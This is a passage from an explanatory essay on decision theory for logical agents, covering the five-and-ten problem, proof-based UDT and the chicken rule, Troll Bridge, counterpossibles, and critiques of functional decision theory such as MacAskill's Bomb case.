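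A's error lasts for a similar reason. A never takes the ten, so it never sees the ten pay out. Rechecking its theorem doesn't reveal the error either, because the proof is valid and the statement is true. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post showed that an agent that uses probabilities can have the same problem. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, but the agent is 99% confident that action 1 would yield 1 and that action 2 would yield 5. It takes action 2 and gets 5. Both of its beliefs were true as material conditionals, so a test that penalises only confidence in false statements would penalise neither.

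Garrabrant describes a version with money at stake in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). The agent gets its estimates from a market in which traders bet on what each action would lead to. The market cancels any bet on an action the agent does not take. A rich enough trader can push down the price of the better action, so the agent avoids it and the market cancels the misleading bets. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

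## Can the proof-searching agent be repaired?

The agent that took the five acted on a proof that made the five look better than the ten. One way to prevent this is to change the order of the search. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure called *proof-based UDT*. The name comes from *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which grew out of Dai's 2009 proposal. In its full form, UDT chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation. The agents considered here mostly observe nothing before they act, so for them a policy is just an action. The procedure takes the code of a universe U and of an agent A inside it:

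```
UDT(U, A):
    for each outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves (A() = a → U() = o):  return a
    return the first action
```

Soares and Fallenstein run the procedure on the Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one program, where the possible payouts are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Both copies choose the same action, so the payout is 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. PA therefore has no proof that either action yields 3, the payout the search tries first. When the search reaches 2, it finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and the procedure returns "cooperate".

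This reasoning has a gap, because the procedure works only if PA cannot prove that the program defects. If PA could prove that, it could also prove that cooperating yields 3, since a material conditional with a false "if" part is true.

### Why the search works when the agent evaluates itself

Suppose the agent is the procedure itself, so it does whatever UDT(U, A) returns. Soares and Fallenstein, drawing on Benson-Tilsen, explain why the gap then closes. Imagine that PA proves the agent does not take some action *a*. PA then also proves that *a* leads to the best outcome, so the search ends while it is still testing that outcome. It can end in two ways:

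- The procedure returns *a*. The agent then takes *a*, and PA has proved something false.
- The procedure returns another action *b*, because PA proves that *b* leads to the best outcome. The agent takes *b*, so it really does get the best outcome.

So if PA proves nothing false, either the agent gets the best outcome there is, or PA cannot rule out any of its actions. In the second case, PA cannot prove a conditional merely by disproving its "if" part, and the agent gets the best outcome that PA can prove for any action. Soares and Fallenstein assume that PA is consistent, but the first case seems to need Benson-Tilsen's slightly stronger assumption that everything PA proves is true.

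In the five-and-ten problem, the search starts with a payout of 10. PA could prove that taking the five yields 10 only by proving that the agent does not take the five. But if the search tested the five first, finding that proof would make the agent take the five, so the proof cannot exist. The search then finds the proof that taking the ten yields 10, and the agent takes the ten.

The procedure needs a halting oracle to determine whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein consider this forgivable because they intend the procedure as a definition of choosing the best action, not as a practical program. More seriously, the best provable outcome may be worse than the best outcome. PA may be too weak to prove what an action leads to, especially if other agents in the universe are searching for proofs about this one. And if the universe involves chance, an action may not have a single outcome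 to prove.

### The program that always returns Low

The procedure accepts the code of any agent, so a theorist might use it to judge agents that do not follow the procedure themselves. Soares and Fallenstein give a case with three actions, High, Med and Low, which yield 3, 2 and 1. The agent is a program that always returns Low. If the procedure tests Med before High, it reports Med as the best action. PA proves that the program does not return Med, and therefore proves that if it returns Med, the outcome is 3.

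The same thing happens with other simple programs. If the procedure tests the actions in the order Med, High, Low, it gives these verdicts:

| Program | Action the procedure calls best | Actual best action |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns High | Med | High |
| Always returns Med | High | High |
| Always returns Low | Med | High |

The first program already does as well as possible, yet the procedure recommends something worse. The second verdict is right only because Med is the one action that PA cannot rule out for that program. PA can prove the output of any program that halts without an oracle, so for every such program in this universe the procedure recommends the first or second action on the list, largely regardless of how good the actions are.

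The self-evaluation argument fails here because the program that always returns Low does not act on the procedure's verdict. When an agent follows the procedure, a spurious proof in favour of Med would make it return Med, which would refute the proof. This program returns Low whatever the procedure recommends, so nothing refutes the spurious proof. Proof-based UDT may therefore be a good way for an agent to choose, but it isn't the procedure Soares and Fallenstein originally asked for, which would identify the best action available to any given agent.

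A theorist could avoid the false verdicts by replacing the agent with other programs and proving what payout each would receive. Benson-Tilsen notes that this gives correct values when the payout depends only on the action. He doesn't use this method because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. The theorist would also have to know which parts of the universe to replace.

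### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed a more direct repair, which Slepnev reported in 2011. The agent first checks each action for a proof that it will not take that action. If it finds one, it takes the action at once. This is the *chicken rule*, and people describe an agent that follows it as playing chicken with the universe.

The rule stops the Löb argument by reversing one of its steps. A proof that the agent would not take the ten helped to keep the agent that took the five from taking the ten, but it would make an agent with the chicken rule take the ten. PA can no longer show that the statement "the agent does not take the ten" would be true if it were provable, so Löb's theorem cannot be used to prove that statement. If everything PA proves is true, PA never proves that the agent will avoid an action, so the agent never has to apply the rule.

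The rule also covers facts that merely accompany the action. Suppose the agent always pictures a bill's number just before taking that bill. A proof that it never pictures a ten, combined with a proof that it pictures a ten before taking one, would give a proof that it does not take the ten. An agent with a halting oracle would detect that this combined proof exists, but one with a limited search might find the first two proofs and miss the combined one.

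Starting the search with the best outcome has the same effect as the chicken rule. In Benson-Tilsen's model, if there is a proof that the agent will not take an action, the agent stores the first utility it tests for that action. If that utility is at least as high as the utility of any possible outcome, the agent takes the ruled-out action as if it were the best one, which contradicts the proof.

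Benson-Tilsen also proves that no other search order guarantees the best result in this class of agents. The agent that tests 0 first for the ten and 5 first for the five would still take the five if the other bill were worth a million, because the argument doesn't depend on the other bill's actual utility. Any search that starts too low for some action can fail in the same way. A more general theorem drops the assumption about search order. It shows that any agent that always halts and does as well as possible in every simple universe must play chicken against each action in turn.

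The rule prevents the agent from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfactory because the agent seems to undermine its self-knowledge on purpose. He also leaves open whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would delete the rule.

The rule also doesn't carry over neatly to agents that use probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to take any action that has probability 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may only give the action an infinitesimal probability. The cosmic-ray case showed that a tiny probability does not make an action's value reliable.

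### The optimality theorem

In November 2014, Fallenstein proved that proof-based UDT does as well as any agent could on a large class of problems. The theorem uses *provability logic*, a simple formal language for statements about what PA can prove. The version of the agent written in this language is called *modal UDT*. A decision problem in this setting is a universe with a slot for an agent. The agent's action can depend on what is provable about the universe, but the agent can't run the universe, since the two programs would then run each other forever.

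The class consists of *provably extensional* problems, in which any two agents that take the same action provably get the same outcome. This definition is meant to capture fair problems, which reward an agent for what it does regardless of how it decides. Newcomb's problem belongs to this class if the predictor runs the agent's program, because the payout then depends only on what that program returns.

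By the theorem, for every provably extensional problem there are true axioms that can be added to PA so that modal UDT, using the stronger theory, gets the best outcome any agent can get. The proof begins by adding the table of what each action leads to. For the two bills, the added axioms are that an agent that takes the five gets 5 and one that takes the ten gets 10. The agent first looks for a proof that some action yields 10. It can now prove that taking the ten does, so it will take the ten unless it first finds a proof that taking the five yields 10. If it found one, it would take the five and, because all the axioms are true, it would get 10. But taking the five yields 5, so there is no such proof.

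*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that the special table, which looks like cheating because it is the function from actions to utilities that Emmy lacked, is unnecessary. Adding a strong enough statement that PA is consistent will do instead. The weakest such statement is that PA does not prove a contradiction. A stronger one is that PA does not prove that PA proves a contradiction, and so on. For each problem in the class, adding some statement in this series makes it possible to prove what every action leads to.

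*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* also shows that modal UDT does at least as well as a given rival on any provably extensional problem if the agent's axioms can prove what the rival would do and what it would get. The results should also hold for the version with the chicken rule.

The theorem still relies on the slot. It compares the agent's outcome with the outcomes other agents would get in the same place, so someone has already decided which part of the universe to replace. But it also shows that an agent given only the closed program, with its own code inside, can act as if it had the function.

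The theorem shows only that each fair problem has some version of modal UDT that solves it. No single version solves every fair problem. For any version V, we can build a universe that works out what V does there, then pays 5 to every agent that does the same and 10 to every agent that does something else. Two agents that take the same action get the same payout, so the problem is fair by the definition, yet V gets only 5. A version with stronger axioms can prove what V does, take the other action and get 10, but the same construction works against that version. It is debatable how much this counts against V, because an agent that beats V either has stronger axioms or happens to take the other action. Neither kind of agent makes better use of what V could prove.

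### When others predict the agent

Outside the class, the obstacles are harder to dismiss. One example uses two universes, each with a left and a right button. The agent wins in the first if PA proves that it presses left, and in the second if PA proves that it presses right. A program that always presses left wins in the first, and one that always presses right wins in the second. But no agent that learns about its universe only from what PA proves can win in both.

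The reason is that, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, so the agent would get the answer "provable" to every question in both universes and press the same button in both. PA can prove this implication. Suppose an agent won in both universes. PA would then prove that the agent presses left in the first and right in the second. Because these choices differ, PA could also prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem is possible only if PA is inconsistent.

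Prediction in these two universes is about as simple as it can be, and neither universe penalizes the agent for how it reasons. The optimality theorem doesn't cover them because the payout depends on what PA can prove about the agent, which can differ from what the agent does.

Predicting well can also cost an agent money. Suppose two players each write a whole number from 1 to 9. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both receive nothing. One player is a proof-searching agent that can read its opponent's code. The opponent's designer has read the agent's code and knows that it works out what the opponent will write and gives the best reply, so she makes her program write 9. The agent proves that writing 1 yields $1 and that writing anything higher yields nothing, so it writes 1.

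If the agent had been a crude program that always wrote 5, the designer would have done best to make her program write 5 too, and the agent would have received $5. Whether the more capable agent made a mistake depends on when the problem begins. Once the opponent is going to write 9, the best reply is 1. But if the problem begins when the designer chooses her program, the agent gets $4 less than it could have because of how it would answer numbers that the opponent never writes. Assessing those answers would require evaluating the agent's whole policy, but proof-based UDT as described here evaluates only single actions.

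### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule makes an agent take any action it proves it won't take, whatever the consequences. The agent should never prove such a thing, but Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which the mere possibility changes what the agent does. Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents the problem as a story about an agent that wants to cross a bridge. A troll underneath will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the formal version, crossing yields −10 if PA is inconsistent and 10 if it is consistent, while not crossing yields 0.

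Let the agent follow the chicken rule, checking first for a proof that it does not cross. If it finds no proof of that kind for either action, it takes the action with the highest provable payout. Let *Q* be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payout is −10". The following argument can be carried out in PA:

1. Suppose PA proves *Q*, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses either because PA proves that it does not cross, or because PA proves that crossing yields 0 or 10.
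3. In the second case, PA has proved two different payouts for crossing, so it again proves that the agent does not cross.
4. That proof makes the agent cross, by the chicken rule. PA can check this too, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payout is −10.
6. So if *Q* is provable, *Q* is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *Q*.

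The agent now has a proof that crossing yields −10 and another that staying yields 0, so it stays. PA never proves that the agent stays, so this is not the old kind of spurious proof. The chicken rule works as intended. The agent still concludes that the bridge would blow up, even though the bridge is safe if PA is consistent.

The problem began as an objection to using length to tell genuine proofs from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier version without the story. In that version, Garrabrant's conjecture about proof length implies that the agent would get 0 from the action it doesn't take, although nothing about that action makes it bad.

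Demski objects to the proof-searching agent's reasoning, not to its decision to stay off the bridge. The agent acts only on what it can prove, and it can't prove that the bridge is safe because it can't prove that PA is consistent. But it should be uncertain what would happen if it crossed. Instead, it is sure of an explosion, and it reasons as if stepping onto the bridge could make PA inconsistent.

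A commenter replied that the reasoning seems sane when put this way: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that I am consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove that, so the bridge blows up, and I had better not cross. This argument has some merit, since an onlooker who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic has failed and expect an explosion.

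Demski answers that the agent should evaluate an action without considering what taking it would reveal about the agent's sanity. He compares the agent to a chess player who can sacrifice her queen to force checkmate in four moves. She thinks that only a bad player would give up a queen, and that a bad player would bungle the next three moves, so she rejects the sacrifice as insane. Her reasoning is circular, since the sacrifice looks insane only because she would reject it. She has to work out where the move leads before she can call it insane.

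The version with probabilities makes refusing look much more like a mistake. This agent crosses if it gives crossing probability 0, and stays if it gives staying probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, as evidential decision theory prescribes, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability 0. An agent that gave this a probability of *q* would value crossing at

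$$10(1-q)-10q=10-20q$$

and should cross if *q* is below a half. But almost the same Löb argument proves that crossing yields −10, and an agent that is certain of whatever is provable stays. It would also stay if the explosion cost only 0.000001, although crossing would then be worth the risk unless *q* were above about 0.9999999. Someone who accepts only proofs can defend staying off the bridge. It is hard to see what defence is open to an agent that is supposed to weigh risks, since the proof leaves it with no risk to weigh.

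The conclusion resembles the cosmic-ray agent's refusal to turn right. Demski draws a similar comparison with the *smoking lesion*, a standard problem in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, much like the toxoplasmosis problem. He thinks proof-based decision theory is fundamentally a form of evidential decision theory, because in both the agent adds the action to what it knows and infers what the world is like.

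### Ways across the bridge

One objection to the problem is that it depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does in a tie. Demski replies that the troll can adapt. If the agent crosses when there is a tie, the troll can count a tie as a dumb reason, and the proof works as before. But this means the problem has to be fitted to the agent.

Another objection is that the agent may not be logically omniscient. The step that lists its possible reasons for crossing assumes that it believes everything PA proves, but a limited reasoner might cross because it hasn't found the proof yet. Demski answers that the agent only has to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. In his example, an agent that learns about mathematics as it goes crosses safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then finds the proof and never crosses again.

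Making the agent sometimes cross at random does not solve the problem if the troll counts a random crossing as a dumb one. An agent that learns only from rewards might also avoid the bridge, because each of its experiments ends in an explosion. That agent can still get across if it starts out confident enough that crossing is good, but no amount of confidence helps an agent that accepts the proof.

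The agent could also stop thinking about the bridge once the thoughts seemed likely to do harm, but it would need a reliable way to know when to stop. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, probably before its other estimates were any good. If it dismissed every unwelcome line of thought, it would also soon be badly wrong about real dangers.

Demski sees the result as a catch-22. Agents of this kind need the chicken rule to block the common sort of spurious proof, which causes the five-and-ten problem, but the rule also supplies the dumb reason that the Troll Bridge argument depends on. He considers that Troll Bridge may be too hard to solve and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to it. Otherwise, they need another way to reject spurious proofs, perhaps a full theory of logical counterfactuals. Such a theory would have to let an agent expect 10 from crossing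 even after it has proved that if it crosses, it gets −10.

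## What would be different if a program gave an output it does not give?

An agent needs a theory on which some counterpossibles are true and others false if it is to expect 10 from crossing the bridge regardless of what it has proved. The standard account of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970, does not supply one. On their account, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the closest possible worlds where A holds, which are those most like ours apart from A. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so there is none in which B fails, and the statement is true whatever B is. Philosophers call such statements *vacuously* true, and *vacuism* is the view that all counterpossibles are true in this way.

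Suppose a program returns 5 and its other options are 10 and 20. Under vacuism, every claim about what an untaken action would pay is true, so 10 and 20 tie. The material conditional led to the same result, although Stalnaker and Lewis designed their account to improve on it, and for ordinary counterfactuals their account does.

Timothy Williamson (not the Williamson who writes with Sandgren) defends vacuism. One of his arguments starts from the usual framework, in which the meaning of a sentence is the set of possible worlds where it is true. Every impossible sentence then has the same meaning, the empty set. In "if the program returned 10, it would return 10 and be paid a million", both halves are impossible, so both have the empty set as their meaning. The same is true of "if the program returned 10, it would return 10", which nobody wants to deny. The framework can't distinguish the two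 statements, so if one is true, both are.

*Williamson on Counterpossibles* describes another of Williamson's arguments, in which someone answers "11" to "What is 5 + 7?" but mistakenly believes that he answered "13". Most people would say that if 5 + 7 were 13, he would have got the sum wrong. Williamson thinks such judgements do not hold up on reflection. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and eleven more steps of the same kind give 0 = 1, so a person with no right answers would also have one right answer.

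### Impossible worlds

The case against vacuism rests mostly on examples. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* takes a pair of statements from Daniel Nolan about Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle, a construction that mathematicians later proved impossible. The first statement is that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. The second is that if he had, they would not have cared. The second seems true and the first false, but vacuism makes both true.

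Soares and Fallenstein give an example from computer science. P = NP is the claim that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists think it is false, but nobody has proved that. We can reason about how the encryption that protects the internet would fail if P equalled NP, and this reasoning would still seem sound after someone proved that P does not equal NP. In classical logic, however, every statement would then follow from the supposition that P equals NP, including the statement that the encryption would hold.

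Many philosophers respond by adding *impossible worlds* to the Stalnaker-Lewis account. Bjerring's *On Counterpossibles* examines this proposal. An impossible world can be as simple as a list of statements that could not all be true. In the closest impossible world where Hobbes squares the circle, the children are still ill and still don't care. Impossible worlds also provide a reply to Williamson. Two impossible sentences can hold in different impossible worlds, so they no longer have the same meaning. And in a world where 5 + 7 is 13, subtracting 1 from both sides may not preserve truth.

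An agent also needs to know which impossible world is closest, and examples about sick children help little with this. When two identical programs defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, there is an impossible world where only the left machine cooperates. Only one output is false there, but the same code gives two different outputs. If both machines cooperate instead, their outputs match but both are false. If we count impossible facts, as Williamson and Sandgren suggest, which of these worlds is closer depends on how we divide them into facts.

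*Relevance logic* changes the rules of inference instead. It requires the "if" part of an implication to bear on the "then" part, so a contradiction no longer implies every statement, and "the program does not return 10" no longer implies "if the program returns 10, it is paid nothing". That removes the step that led the proof-searching agent to take the five. But if we keep the fact that the program returns 5 and suppose that it returns 10, then 5 equals 10, and subtracting 5 from both sides gives 0 = 5. Each step is about these numbers, so a relevance logician has no obvious reason to object, yet the payouts of 0, 5 and 10 are now equal. Preventing this requires giving up the fact that the program returns 5, and probably some of the facts about its code that imply it. Relevance logic has no rule for choosing which facts to give up.

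How far we should follow the consequences of supposing something impossible also depends on why we are supposing it. Mathematicians often suppose the opposite of what they want to prove and accept every consequence, because they are looking for a contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, for instance, they may suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together, add 1, and continue from there. Someone making a choice has to stop before reaching a contradiction.

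### Altering one mathematical fact

*How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, 2017) suggests how to stop. It uses structural equations, the tool behind causal graphs, to explain physical facts that seem to hold partly because of mathematical ones. One example is the North American cicadas that emerge every 13 years. A prime number of years helps them avoid predators with shorter cycles. A predator that appears every two years would meet 12-year cicadas each time they emerged, but 13-year cicadas only every 26 years. So if 13 were not prime, these cicadas would not have 13-year life cycles.

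To test this claim, we change the fact about 13, hold other facts fixed, and use the equations to work out what happens to the cicadas. Suppose 13 equals 2 × 6. If multiplication is still repeated addition, then 6 + 6 is 13, and Williamson's subtractions lead to 0 = 1. To avoid this, we can change the factors of 13 but leave addition alone. The two-year predator then meets the cicadas every 13 years, and a 13-year cycle loses its advantage.

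In *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation*, Tump (2021) objects that changing a fact about one number changes the structure of the numbers, so the counterfactual is no longer about the natural numbers. A similar objection applies to programs, since a program that returned 10 would be different from the one that returns 5.

For an agent, the harder problem is deciding where the change should stop. In the cicada example, we know which physical fact we want to explain, so we know what the change has to reach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two sides disagree about whether the change stops at the left machine or also reaches the copy, and neither choice leads to a contradiction.

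### Choosing the output of a function

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the main attempt to use counterpossibles to make decisions. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that the agent computes. The agent asks which output would lead to the best result.

Yudkowsky and Soares's central example is a pair of working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too, although neither causes the other to show it. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. They also count causal dependence as subjunctive dependence, as when a scribe copies down what a calculator shows. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, that is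 only a coincidence, because buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

The rule is

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[V\mid \mathrm{do}\big(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a\big)\right]$$

Here *P* is the agent's probabilities, *x* is what it has observed, *V* is utility, and 𝔼 is expected value. *G* is a graph like Pearl's, except that it also contains logical facts, such as the output of a function. The expression with underlined letters is the node for the output of the agent's own decision function. The agent can refer to this node by quining, without knowing its value. As in Pearl's method, "do" sets the node to *a* and passes the change along the arrows. An agent following CDT would intervene on its physical action instead.

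In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the function's output to both the agent's action and the prediction, and a separate node determines whether the prediction is accurate.

1. Set the output to "one box". The agent takes one box, and the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. The value is $990,000.
2. Set the output to "both boxes". The agent takes both, and the opaque box is full with probability 0.01. The value is $11,000.
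3. Return "one box".

EDT gives the same two numbers. But like CDT, FDT can evaluate an action the agent is certain not to take, and an FDT agent turns right in the cosmic-ray case because no arrow runs from the function to the ray.

The theorist can use the rule too. Suppose she knows that the agent took one box, that the prediction was accurate and that the opaque box held the million. She sets the output to "both boxes" and keeps the prediction accurate, which makes the opaque box empty, so taking both would have brought $1,000. This gives the untaken action a definite value, but she needs the graph to calculate it.

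### Where does the graph come from?

Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to construct the graph. They point out that CDT also needs one. But they concede that Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, while nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Proof search can replace the graph, but it may find spurious proofs.

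A physical description of two computers contains no node for the algorithm they run. Someone has to identify the algorithm, separate it from the transistors, and find everything else that runs it. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a method for doing this would still recognise a copy written in another programming language or deliberately obscured.

With unlimited computing power, we can determine whether two programs that always halt compute the same function, even if their code differs. We write a third program that runs both on every possible input and stops if their outputs ever differ, then use a halting oracle to determine whether it stops. If it never does, the two programs compute the same function.

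Computing the same function is too weak a test when programs take no input. Any two such programs that return "defect" compute the same function, even if one works through the Prisoner's Dilemma and the other contains only the instruction "defect". If the first had cooperated, the second would presumably still have defected, so cooperating is better against a true copy but worse against the one-line program. Requiring identical code would separate these cases, but it would also exclude a copy with one variable renamed, so FDT needs a test between the two.

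Partial matches are harder still, because the frequency of matching isn't enough to determine which graph to draw. An opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time might run the agent's algorithm and then reverse the answer one time in five. Soares and Fallenstein would like the graph to show this opponent's action depending on both the algorithm and a random variable. Cooperating is then better. But an unrelated program might also have matched the agent in 80% of past games by coincidence. In that case no arrow should connect the two, and defecting is better.

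Even with every node identified, we would still need a rule for how a change to one logical fact affects others. Soares and Fallenstein ask what should happen to an algorithm that correlates with the agent's without referring to it, or to another agent that uses an imperfect model of the original agent. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) raises the same question about the function itself. Suppose the function returns one answer to problem P and another to problem P′. If we imagine a different answer to P, can we hold the answer to P′ fixed? If not, FDT may recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

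Schwarz, who had refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, also doubts that the supposition leaves the agent with coherent probabilities. An agent that supposes a different output must still be certain of elementary arithmetic, but arithmetic implies that the function does not have that output. The agent would therefore give probability 1 to some statements and probability 0 to something they imply. In the comments on a later critique of FDT, Demski replied that newer methods can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements without requiring an agent to be certain of everything that follows from what it knows. He added that these methods have so far produced conditional probabilities rather than counterfactuals.

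The agent could imagine being the kind of agent that makes a different choice, rather than suppose something impossible. Such agents exist in ordinary possible worlds, and Schwarz sees no reason why FDT should not use them. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant, in which the agent imagines running a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor still predicts the original function. To make the prediction match the choice, the agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicts the original function behaves as if it were the replacement, so it would still need to know what depends on its function.

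Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. People reason comfortably about the consequences of mathematical claims that may turn out to be contradictory, and they can sometimes notice when someone is predicting them. An FDT agent also needs only a small part of a general theory of counterpossibles, because it only has to work out what depends on its own function. These are fair reasons to keep looking for a method, but people disagree about the Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy, so human judgement does not provide an agreed standard for testing one.

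Some game theorists do without the missing graph by assuming that predictions depend on choices. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) studies players who correctly predict one another in every possible world, so if one player had chosen differently, the others would have predicted that choice. Fourny's procedure repeatedly removes outcomes that give a player less than that player could guarantee if only the remaining outcomes were possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, which rules out the two outcomes where someone gets 0. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain, so cooperating now guarantees 2, which rules out mutual defection. Fourny proves that in games without ties, at most one outcome survives, and sometimes none does. If one survives, no other outcome is better for everyone. The procedure works for players who satisfy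 its assumption, but a theorist would still have to find out whether two given machines do.

### Does physics determine which function a machine computes?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) doubts that there is a correct graph. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours but puts a minus sign before its answer exactly when ours does not. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the two calculators run different algorithms. If it means "positive", they run the same algorithm and write the answers differently. MacAskill thinks the physical facts do not determine which description is correct, and that the same is true of a predictor simulating an agent. Whether FDT recommends taking one box would then depend on an arbitrary choice of how to read the symbols.

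One commenter replied that we can translate the outputs. If the agent says "one box" and its simulation says "une boîte", the agent can compare what happens if both choose one box with what happens if both choose two. This seems right for the calculators, since even if the foreign one adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, its display still depends on the sum.

The reply is less convincing if any translation is allowed. MacAskill points out that most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones, and that many such mappings exist. If some process in the US economy matched the agent's algorithm under one of them, imagining a different output would mean imagining a different economy. Demski agrees that a successful account must rule this out, but he thinks we need facts anyway about which computations are running, for instance to determine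 whether an organism is suffering.

We could rule out many mappings by requiring a match on all inputs, not just one. A calculator counts as adding because it would show the right answer whichever keys someone pressed, and few processes in an economy would pass that test. The test uses counterfactuals about the machine to decide which function it computes, but these are ordinary counterfactuals about pressing keys, so the account need not be circular. However, the test is easier to apply to a calculator with a keyboard than to a predictor that ran one simulation and then died.

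MacAskill also doubts that FDT gives the intended answer in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor doesn't run the agent's algorithm, so an agent following FDT would presumably treat the link as a coincidence and take both boxes. Several commenters accepted this, because an agent can't change its nationality by taking one box. Demski suggested a partial dependence. If 10% of Scots take both boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children, and the agent is one of them, a different choice by the agent might go with a different choice by the rest of that 10%, which might or might not be enough to change the prediction. MacAskill calls the theory "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". The nationality case supports this criticism, since even FDT's defenders can't calculate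 its answer without deciding what depends on what.

A related worry is that FDT switches suddenly from taking two boxes to taking one as a simple physical process gradually turns into a predictor. Vaniver, a commenter, replied that any rule for choosing the best option produces sudden switches. If a hotel slowly raises its price, at some point you choose a different hotel. But at that point the two hotels are about equally good, whereas in MacAskill's case the advantage of taking one box jumps from −$1,000 to $979,000 as soon as the process counts as running the function.

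Uncertainty would make this change gradual. If the agent gives probability *r* to the prediction depending on its function, it should take one box when

$$979{,}000\,r>1{,}000\,(1-r)$$

which means when *r* is greater than about 0.001. A real agent could reasonably be that unsure about almost any good predictor. A theorist who already knows every physical fact can't be uncertain in this way, unless there is some further fact about dependence that she doesn't know.

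Demski defended FDT partly by arguing that its rivals also need logical counterfactuals, because if physics is mathematics, changing a physical fact means changing a mathematical one. A commenter objected that we can change the state of a physical system and calculate what follows without altering any mathematics, although the change may violate a physical law. Demski later withdrew this argument. He also made a stronger one, that a robot playing against an exact simulation of itself might learn that its choices and the simulation's always match long before it learned that they run on separate computers.

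### When the answer is to take the bomb

MacAskill argues that FDT would give bad advice even if somebody completed the graph, and uses a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. You can see a bomb in Left that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. Her predictions were wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and nobody will ever predict you again.

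FDT recommends Left. If your function returned "Left" in this situation, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and left the bomb out. If burning to death is as bad as losing *D* dollars, then under FDT Left has an expected loss of *D*/10<sup>24</sup> and Right has a certain loss of $100, so Left is better unless *D* is more than 10<sup>26</sup>. MacAskill replies that you know what is in both boxes and should choose the better one.

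Demski answers that, as the case is described, an agent that takes Left is extraordinarily unlikely to end up in this situation. Criticising the agent for burning is like criticising a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost. Other commenters asked what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb and you do see one, the predictor must have made her rare mistake, and you should take Right. If it saw the bomb, you might be the simulation yourself, and your choice would then help determine whether the real person faces a bomb.

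The theorist's calculation differs from the agent's because she knows everything that happened. Suppose an agent takes Left and burns. The theorist knows that the predictor made a mistake, so she holds the mistake fixed when she applies the rule. If the function had returned "Right", the predictor would have wrongly predicted Left and put no bomb there, so the agent would have lost at most $100. The theorist therefore finds that Right is the better output, even though the same rule and graph gave Left for the agent, whose probabilities come from before the prediction.

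Schwarz gives a case in which a different FDT output would change something even further in the past. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist, and he thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were not to have children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Suppose, for illustration, that a miserable life is worth 1, a happy childless life 10 and not existing 0. If the father followed FDT with probability *q*, having children is worth 1 and not having them is worth 10(1 − *q*), so FDT recommends having children when *q* is greater than 0.9. The man knows that he exists, but FDT's calculation still includes the possibility that he doesn't.

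One reader argued that the case leads to an infinite regress, since the father must have reasoned about the grandfather in the same way. Schwarz replied that he meant the links to be probable rather than certain, which makes the case possible. In the discussion of *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a defence of FDT, another reader accepted the verdict and said that an agent that does well would have the children.

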